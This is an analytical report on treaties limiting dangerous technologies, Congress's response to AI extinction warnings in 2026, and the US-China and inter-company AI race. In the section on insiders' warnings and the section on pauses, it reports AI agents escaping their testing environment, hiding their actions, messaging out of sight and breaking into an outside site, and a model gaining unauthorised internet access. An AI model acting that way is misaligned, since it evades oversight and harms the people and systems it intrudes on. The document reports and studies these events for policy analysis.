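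The ozone treaty fits poorly with Rabitz's argument that weak early rules tend to harden without changing much. CFCs had been in use for half a century, so lock-in should have been strong. But a refrigerator with a different gas still keeps food cold, and few users cared which gas it used. Rabitz accepts that agreement is easier when every important state expects a technology's harm to exceed its benefit, which became true of CFCs once substitutes were expected soon.

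### The ozone layer in 2026

The treaty's members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The UN's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continued. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports these dates and says that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole appeared. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

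The ozone hole varies from year to year, so a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes its size to unusually strong polar winds. It reports that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

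One remaining gap in the ozone treaty is its exemption for substances that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators allowed it because they expected only about 0.5 per cent to escape and thought production would decline. Instead, use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study that found these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. Members postponed a decision on the exemption in 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

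Cheating on the ozone treaty is easier to catch than cheating on the germ weapons ban was. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was making a banned CFC again, and they traced much of it to eastern China, where production then fell. Such cheating can be detected only where there are instruments to measure it. At their meeting in November 2026, the treaty's members could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions.

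### What set these cases apart

The table roughly compares AI with earlier cases. The first two ended in agreements that worked, at least on their own terms. The Soviet Union broke the treaty on germ weapons, and the other cases ended without an adequate limit.

| Case | Visible harm | Producers | Substitute | Checking from outside | Advantage from being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-air tests, 1963 | Strontium-90 in teeth | Four countries | Underground tests | Easy | Small by then |
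| CFCs, 1987 | A hole nobody could explain | About 20 companies | Coming, but dearer | Fairly easy | Small, except in substitutes |
| Atomic bombs, 1946 | Two ruined cities | One country | None | Very hard | Large |
| Germ weapons, 1972 | Little | A few countries | Nuclear weapons, for some | Very hard | Small |
| MIRVs, 1970 | None | One country | Single warheads | Easy during testing | Large but brief |
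| Leaded petrol, 1926 | Deaths in factories | One company | Alcohol, but dearer | Easy | Patent kept rivals out |

Easy checking seems to have mattered more to these agreements than visible harm or a small number of producers. No harm was more visible than Hiroshima, yet it did not lead rivals to agree on controlling nuclear weapons, and the ozone treaty succeeded even though CFCs had the most producers. The test ban became possible when negotiators left out underground tests, which were hard to check. But easy checking was not enough, because warnings about leaded petrol and MIRVs went unheeded even though anyone could have checked petrol for lead and each superpower could have watched for the other's MIRV tests.

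In both successes, the rivals could also keep most of what they wanted. Generals could go on developing bombs, and chemical companies could go on selling refrigerants. Leaded petrol also had a substitute, alcohol, but GM and its partners had no patent on it. DuPont, by contrast, expected to profit from replacing CFCs. When costs are similar, who gets to sell the substitute may matter a good deal.

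### Does it take a shock?

The push for a test ban began after the Castle Bravo disaster and neared its end when the Cuban missile crisis occurred, which seems to support the common view that governments act only after a disaster or a near miss. The ozone case supports it less clearly. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 based on a theory and some measurements, before anyone had observed the ozone layer thinning. Governments agreed to the 1987 cuts after scientists had discovered the ozone hole but before they had established its cause. Only the decision to give up CFCs completely came after scientists had observed damage and could explain it.

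So a shock was not necessary for a precaution that required little sacrifice, but may have been for one that required a lot. A shock is plainly not sufficient, as the failure to control atomic energy after Hiroshima shows. It can also direct effort to the part of the danger people have just seen. The deaths of 1924 led to safer factories for making leaded petrol, and the fallout of the 1950s led to underground tests. Both changes reduced the visible problem while the larger one grew.

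Two successes show that rivals can sometimes agree on a limit and keep to it, but they show very little about why. Five features, each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and six cases cover at most six of those combinations. The features also depend on each other, since a good substitute makes it less valuable to be first with the original. And features that fit are easy to find when the outcomes are already known. A fairer test would take every danger on which governments opened treaty talks in some period, have people who did not know the results judge which features each case had, and then check whether their judgments predicted which talks succeeded.

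## Attention to AI risk: rival concerns and the warnings of September 2026

People who worry about different risks from AI often accuse each other of causing a distraction. Since 2023 some researchers and campaigners have argued that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as wrongful arrests after face recognition software picks out the wrong person. Others reply that today's problems take up time governments need for the larger danger. In September 2026 employees of Anthropic, a leading AI company, said publicly that AI could kill everyone. Congress passed no law in response before the midterm elections, possibly because the election campaign crowded out both kinds of concern.

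### The case that extinction talk is a distraction

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics objected that such statements drew attention away from people AI was already harming.

1. *Attention is limited.* Officials, reporters and funders can deal with only a few problems at once.
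2. *Both concerns draw on the same supply.* The people who would deal with extinction are the ones who would otherwise deal with biased hiring software.
3. *One takes from the other.* Extra attention to extinction comes out of attention to present harms, and not out of attention to tax or football.

Hardly anyone disputes that attention is limited, but the other two premises need evidence. A newspaper with one AI reporter has to choose between the two stories, unless it hires a second reporter and runs less sport.

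In *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that concentrating on extinction could keep society from dealing with the harm AI does today. They also thought extinction very unlikely, partly because an AI that killed everyone would lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips. Their argument also depends on extinction being unlikely, because if it were a serious possibility, some loss of attention to present harms might be worth accepting. The point about power stations and chips gets weaker as machines take over more of that work.

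The critics' argument is strongest where places and time are limited. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and focused on the risks of the most advanced models. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, complained in an open letter that the summit marginalised the people most affected by AI. A two-day summit has a limited number of seats and sessions, so time spent on losing control of AI leaves less for automated welfare decisions. Even so, Britain might not have held the summit if nobody had been talking about extinction.

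Some critics add that companies gain from the diversion. The *Nature* editorial that Huw Price criticised complained that talk of doomsday let executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that critics were accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Both motives are plausible, but neither requires anyone to be distracted, since a company could profit from looking dangerously powerful while the public worried just as much about biased software. The charge of substitution, which fits the makers of leaded petrol, holds only if people drop their other demands.

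### Testing the claim on the public

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi looked for this effect in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, some read about harm it was already doing to society, and others read about its benefits. Participants then reported how much various AI risks concerned them.

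Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Overall, they were much more worried about present harms than about extinction.

The experiments were probably large enough to detect a fairly small fall. If the 10,800 people had formed four equal groups, comparing two groups of 2,700 would give a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations, or roughly a twentieth of a point on a typical five-point scale. Each experiment alone was less precise, but a large distraction effect would still have been hard to miss.

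The result is good evidence against a finite pool of worry about AI. It is weaker evidence about attention, because participants rated each risk separately. They also read only a few headlines, whereas the critics are concerned about months of news coverage. A survey of the public cannot show whether a senator cancels a hearing on hiring software, an editor moves a reporter or a foundation redirects a grant.

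Erich Grunewald looked for signs of such choices in *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023). He examined new policies, internet searches, the social media followings of people who campaign against present harms, and the funding of organisations that do the same. He found little sign in any of them that attention to present harms had fallen since extinction became a prominent subject. President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI, for example, covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as dangerous models. Two days later, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest.

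Grunewald does not consider this evidence conclusive. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made people more interested in everything about AI, so the figures would show a rise in attention to present harms even if it had doubled when it might otherwise have tripled. His evidence and the experiments make a large, general distraction unlikely, but particular committees or funders may still have dropped one subject for the other.

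Congress's record gives some support to the opposite claim, that present harms crowd out extreme ones. In May 2025 it made publishing intimate images of people without their consent a crime, including images faked with AI. It has passed nothing comparable on the loss of control over advanced AI. In late September 2026 the only AI measure it could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on the cost of electricity for AI, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). But this looks more like a difference in how hard the measures were to pass than like crowding out. Voters already cared about what they paid for electricity, and neither chamber had agreed on a safety bill that the electricity measure could displace.

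### What the insiders said

Congress already had a detailed warning from that summer. *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026) recounts how, from May to July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents worked together to escape their testing environment and tried to hide what they had done. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published technical reports. Carson runs an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, but he relies on these reports for the facts.

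On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that executives toned this down for the press but expressed fear in private. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* describes his work as pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from enormous amounts of text. He had therefore been helping to make models more capable, though some newspapers called him a safety researcher. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic, and gave up his shares when he left.

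Two people still at Anthropic agreed with him the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought the company was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that senior employees were generally the most worried. The following Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said within hours that they agreed.

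Coxon's resignation cost him money, which is some evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. VandeHei and Allen took the warnings seriously but called them vague and impossible to check. Hubinger gave a number without a calculation to support it. The reports on the escaped agents fit the definition of an available warning better, because they described what had happened in enough detail for others to examine.

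Yet it was Coxon's post that set off the rush in Congress. The summer recess can't explain why, because most members were still away when they reacted to him. Hilgartner and Bosk's idea that problems compete through drama fits fairly well. A young man who gives up a fortune to say that his colleagues fear for everyone's lives makes a more dramatic story than a technical report, even one that describes AI systems plotting on a message board.

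### The answers from Washington

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wanted a special session on AI. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, as CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

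Johnson thought the fears of extinction were overstated. He said in an interview that companies could regulate themselves, and that the United States would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed into an emergency session (eNCA, *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act*, 2026).

By Monday 14 September, President Donald Trump had rejected calls for AI safety rules three times in three days, according to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). He called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president with a high IQ. He added that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. In a post quoted in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026), he wrote, "Whoever wins AI, wins." A week later he was still mocking people who predicted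 disaster, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026).

On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal documents (The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026)). The order gave ordinary AI the name of the technology that Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to ban, superintelligence. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives had met at the White House beforehand and signed a separate accord.

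Opinion did not divide neatly by party. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator about to retire, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to take the lead. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, joined Sanders, a socialist, in urging a slowdown. In *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, Oliphant (2026) called this perhaps the strangest sight of the week. The senior Democrat on a congressional committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility.

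### Plenty of bills and no majority

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by mid-September, as Bullis (2026) notes in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several that dealt with extreme risks. The main proposals differed considerably.

- **Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan** would make large developers publish how they handle risk, including whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Their bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years.
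- **Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran** would require a "kill switch" for powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.
- **Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal** would have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control.
- **John Kennedy** wanted a kill switch that the companies would control, not the government.
- **Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar** announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

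Senate negotiators were also discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had not published the text of a bill.

Coxon drew attention to these bills, but some of their sponsors had taken up AI long before the alarm. Obernolte and Trahan had a draft by early June, when a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Senate Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were building on a bill they had got through committee in the previous Congress.

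None of the bills had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Kennedy planned to ask on 16 September for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. He thought any other route "would be impossible" before the midterms and unlikely in the session after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Less than two weeks later, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said their talks had stalled. No committee would act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

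### Four working days

The House returned on 14 September with four working days left before a six-week recess for the campaign, which is very little time for a bill that changes the rules for an entire industry.

The shortage of time was partly a choice, however, because House leaders control the calendar and Luna and others had asked them for more. Johnson said he objected to an emergency session because new rules would help China, so he would have had the same objection in a year without an election.

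The campaign also gave Democrats a reason to wait. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, called AI an enormous issue that should be a top priority in the *next* Congress. A party that expects to win in November can write its own bill in January, so it has less reason to accept a compromise in September. In that case, the election hindered legislation by changing the bargaining rather than by taking up everyone's attention.

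If Hubinger's 10 per cent were spread evenly over ten years, the risk would be about 0.35 per cent in any four months, such as the wait from September to January. A law that removed a tenth of that risk would save roughly 120,000 American lives in expectation over those months. The real figure is surely much lower, because a new law takes months to have any effect and the people who fear extinction mostly fear future models. VandeHei and Allen stress that nobody was calling AI an immediate threat. Still, anyone who accepts something like Hubinger's estimate should worry about even short delays. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would not, and much of Congress seems to have been closer to that view.

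### Between September and December

By early December, Congress had still not set a federal standard for advanced AI. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) treats a federal standard as possible under the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers from January. Until then, companies face a voluntary security review, which the government introduced in early August, before Coxon's resignation.

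The states had acted earlier and done more. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois adopted a law in July 2026 that will also require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). All three laws predate the September warnings, so none was a response to Coxon. They help explain the fight over federal bills, because an override could cancel rules that some states already have.

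Other news soon competed for attention, though much of it was also about AI. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, and Smith suggests that investors were reacting to the change of power in Congress. In late November the British government's cyber security agency reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). A run of computer outages, one of which grounded flights across the United States, also led people to ask about AI, although officials found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them (Associated Press, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

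If related news helps a warning get noticed, as it seemed to with disasters, attacks by AI agents may have kept attention on AI risk. The attacks could also narrow the response. A senator who has just read about hackers may want only a bill on computer security.

### Did attention follow Downs's cycle?

Worry about AI has not risen and fallen as Downs would predict. The Pew Research Center reports in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) that 50 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, up from 37 per cent in 2021. The figure had reached 52 per cent by 2023 and then barely moved. In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, most adults said AI was developing too fast.

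Political attention fits the cycle better. In 2023 the Senate held a series of forums on AI, governments met at the British summit, and the United States and Britain each set up an AI safety institute. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told other leaders that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. The American institute survived, as Downs would have expected, but the Trump administration removed "safety" from its name.

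The autumn of 2026 is harder to fit into Downs's sequence. He puts enthusiasm before the counting of costs, but Johnson was warning about China five days after Coxon's post, before Congress had returned. Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue on the campaign trail. Perhaps voters lost interest in September's warnings within weeks, or perhaps most of them had never been as alarmed as people in Washington were. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need answers to the same survey question from before, during and after September, along with a count of news stories about extinction. A poll on whether AI is moving too fast wouldn't be enough, because people can hold that opinion for years while rarely thinking about it.

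### Too busy, or unconvinced?

The main alternative to distraction as an explanation is that lawmakers paid attention to the warning and disagreed about it. Their own accounts, mostly from Roll Call's report of 15 September, tend to support this.

| Who | What stood in the way, by their own account |
|---|---|
| Donald Trump | The danger is a hoax, and existing powers are enough |
| Mike Johnson | The danger is overstated, and new rules would help China |
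| John Thune | He backed a bill, but there was too much else going on |
| John Barrasso, Senate Republican whip | No agreed solution, little time and other priorities |
| Ted Cruz | No agreement with Democrats |
| Maria Cantwell, senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee | Republicans want rules that are too weak and might override the states |

Only Thune and Barrasso mentioned other business, and Barrasso also said there was no solution ready for a vote. The rest disagreed about the size of the danger, the downsides of acting or the right remedy. These public statements may not reveal the politicians' real reasons, since lack of time is a convenient excuse for anyone who doesn't want to oppose a popular measure openly.

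But lawmakers were not paying close attention. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that Tuesday, a week after Coxon's post. Committees that deal with security, jobs, energy and consumer protection share responsibility for AI but rarely act together. Many members seem not to have heard enough to judge a bill, even if they have heard enough to take a side.

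The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still supported Senator Ruben Gallego's proposal for a special committee on AI. The lawmaker thought it would be a waste for their own staff to learn the subject when the committee could do it for them. This reasoning fits Herbert Simon's argument that attention is scarce and should be allocated efficiently. Even a sceptic can support such a committee because it requires so little, as was true of removing the Broad Street pump handle.

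Carson's first request, that companies be required to report serious incidents during training and testing, would be a similarly small burden. But the most comprehensive safety bill in the House combined its disclosure rules with a three-year override of state laws. This gave some Democrats and safety advocates who wanted disclosure a reason to oppose the bill, and made disclosure part of a much larger dispute.

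The new Congress will provide a better test because the campaign will be over. A safety bill should start moving early in 2027 if the campaign was the main obstacle, but if the obstacle was disagreement, members will repeat the same arguments about China and the states. Trump could also veto whatever Congress passes, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both chambers required to override him.

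## Competition in AI: companies, states and the argument that slowing down means losing

Mike Johnson's statement that emergency rules would mean losing the race to China is a short version of an argument with four premises.

1. *Decisive advantage.* The first country with superintelligence could overpower all the others.
2. *A determined rival.* China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't.
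3. *No reliable agreement.* Neither country could trust the other to keep a promise to stop.
4. *A better winner.* Superintelligence would be safer in American hands than in Chinese ones.

If all four claims are true, an American slowdown would only change who gets superintelligence first. If the first claim is false, losing the race might be tolerable, and if the second claim is false, the United States has no rival to race against.

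### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He supports the first premise with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive. The leader might even find and destroy the submarines and mobile missiles that a nuclear power relies on to retaliate.

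He thought China could compete. It could already make adequate chips, and in ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States' entire total. It could steal the rest, because security at American laboratories was poor. A stolen model that could do AI research might even put China ahead, if China took less care in using it.

Aschenbrenner objects to a treaty because he thinks a country could gain too much by cheating. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built a few more would have gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could gain that lead through a secret crash programme. On the fourth premise, he fears that a dictator with obedient robot police and soldiers could never be overthrown. He doesn't claim to know that American values are right, and wants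 a world in which people can still find and correct their mistakes.

He also takes the danger of losing control seriously, and thinks a lead is the best protection against it. A country can stop for six months to make its AI safer if it is two years ahead, but not if it is two months ahead. In his account, once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a share of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous uses. *Racing to the Precipice* supports part of his argument, since the leader in its model can be more careful the further ahead it is.

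A lead in AI makes people safer only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down. The United States didn't slow its nuclear weapons programs when it learned that Germany had no bomb, or that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles.

### Sears's theory applied to AI

Nathan Sears counted AI among the dangers that governments had failed to treat as threats to humanity, in AI's case because they saw it mainly as a source of national power. He died two months before the heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Judged by his three conditions, the prospects now look mixed. The balance of power is changing fast, and President Trump calls the danger a hoax. But some of the richest companies in the world are asking for limits in 2026, whereas the scientists who wanted limits in 1946 had little political experience and no money.

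Gideon Futerman used the theory against Aschenbrenner. He argues that calling superintelligence a weapon America must have first helps start the race Aschenbrenner predicts. A government would be unlikely to pay for such an expensive project without this kind of scare, so without it a pause might mean giving up fairly little. Futerman also doubts that officials would give up part of a lead after hearing for years that the nation's survival depended on it. He thinks negotiations would have one advantage over the atomic negotiations of 1946, because nobody has superintelligence yet and so neither side would have to disarm first.

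The point about money has become less convincing. Private investors have paid for what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and they did so mostly to make a profit.

### Does the argument for racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant the first premise and argue that it makes racing a terrible idea. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that country would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this:

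- China might not understand what was at stake, but then China wouldn't be racing.
- The United States might hide the project, but an enormous data centre is hard to hide.
- China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to be careful.

Even winning the race could endanger the United States. An AI that can defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. Whoever controlled it, whether a company or a few officials, would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should prefer that neither builds superintelligence, which makes the situation a trust dilemma.

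They give an example in which a country should still race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. It should then build, because 10 is less than 20. But an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would make holding back the better choice, even though China might still break it. If American officials put the risk of losing control at only 1 per cent, the same agreement wouldn't justify holding back. Much of the disagreement over treaties is therefore about how dangerous the technology is.

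*The Manhattan Trap* is least convincing on how easily a country could check whether others were complying with such an agreement. It assumes that a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary commercial AI. In 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding tools, and they can use the same chips for both kinds of work. Satellite images can show how many buildings there are but not what is running inside them. Inspectors could find out, but they might also learn secrets that a government or company has good reason to keep. The paper acknowledges this trade-off and suggests it would be manageable because the benefit of a treaty would be so large.

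### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave another answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They reject both a voluntary pause and an American crash programme. They think a pause would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could check that others were complying. They think a crash programme would fail because China would react before it was finished.

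They expect a standoff that they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would first spy on the project, then secretly sabotage its training runs, then openly attack its data centres or power stations with computer viruses, and as a last resort bomb them. Knowing this, neither side would try to gain dominance. Burying a data centre to protect it would be slow and hugely expensive, and insiders or hackers could still damage it.

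The plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, which relies on the threat of sabotage, doesn't require trust, but it does require each side to know when the other has crossed the line. That is harder to recognise than a missile launch, because AI has improved a little every month. A country could wait too long for proof, or act too early and start a war over a routine improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections and a clear ladder of responses to reduce that danger. With these additions, their plan needs much of what a treaty would need, with the threat of sabotage as the penalty for breaking it.

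### Is China running?

Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party recognized the importance of AGI. He was guessing what a rival would do, as Arthur Compton had guessed about Germany in 1942, but better evidence is now available.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has said since its early days that it aims to build AGI, and in September 2025 the head of Alibaba, another Chinese company, described superintelligence as its eventual goal. According to Axios, Chinese models that anyone can download were closing the gap with American ones by July 2026. In December TechNode reported that Huawei's chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models, so American restrictions on chip sales have not stopped China from running advanced AI.

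China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 concentrates on getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices. Its targets are for how widely people use AI, and the government could meet all of them without building superintelligence.

China also has much less computing power in any one place. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. This compares sites, not countries, and China could connect several sites or build more. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, the Chinese site would need about two and a half years to overcome this fourteenfold gap and match what the American site can do today. The best Chinese models are only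 some months behind, which suggests that Chinese companies make up much of the difference through good engineering, learning from American work, or both.

The most surprising evidence is an essay that *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published in November 2026. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication.

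The essay may be a sign that Chinese leaders would welcome restraint on both sides. A sceptic would reply that a country in second place has good reason to praise limits, as the Soviet Union did in 1946 while it was building a reactor. The essay alone cannot rule out either reading, but it is some evidence that China's leaders understand the danger well enough to bargain over it.

The evidence is stronger overall for a race between companies than for a Chinese state programme to reach superintelligence first. That could change quickly. Signs of such a programme would include the government taking chips away from ordinary users, gathering the best researchers into one organisation, or building a site many times larger than Huawei's. American officials could look for all of these without slowing AI development.

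### Promises that depend on other companies

Competition between American companies is easier to observe, partly because their safety policies address it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and make sure that it did not add much to the overall risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception, on the grounds that if a rival had already created a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it.

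This reasoning works for one company at a time. Suppose a careless company creates a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, and four others each decide that another 2 per cent would be a small addition. If the risks are independent, the total is nearly 10 per cent, and each company can truthfully say that the others created most of it.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that commitments by one company made little sense if competitors were moving ahead quickly. This is a clear case of a company loosening a commitment because of competition. The change may also have been honest, since a promise has little value if managers don't expect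 to keep it.

By late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international system that could slow AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

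Competition can also keep a warning from reaching people who need it. METR, which tests AI models independently, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could speed up other developers. That reason is believable, and even public-spirited if faster rivals would make everyone less safe. The redactions left legislators and other scientists with the conclusion but without most of the grounds for it.

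### The pauses of 2026

Competition does not rule out all restraint. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026, after its agents' escape that summer, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, suspending both training and evaluation of its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), such training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

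Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft, and said that no particular incident had forced the decision. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

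OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The setback was probably bearable, because an eleven-day pause would use up about an eighth of a three-month lead, and even in the simplest race model a leader can give up some of its lead for safety. A company whose AI breaks into other firms' computers also has ordinary commercial reasons to stop and fix it. The pauses therefore show that competition leaves some room for caution, but they don't show whether a company would stop for a year.

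### A limit that everyone could share

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that all the leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep people in charge while AI keeps improving.

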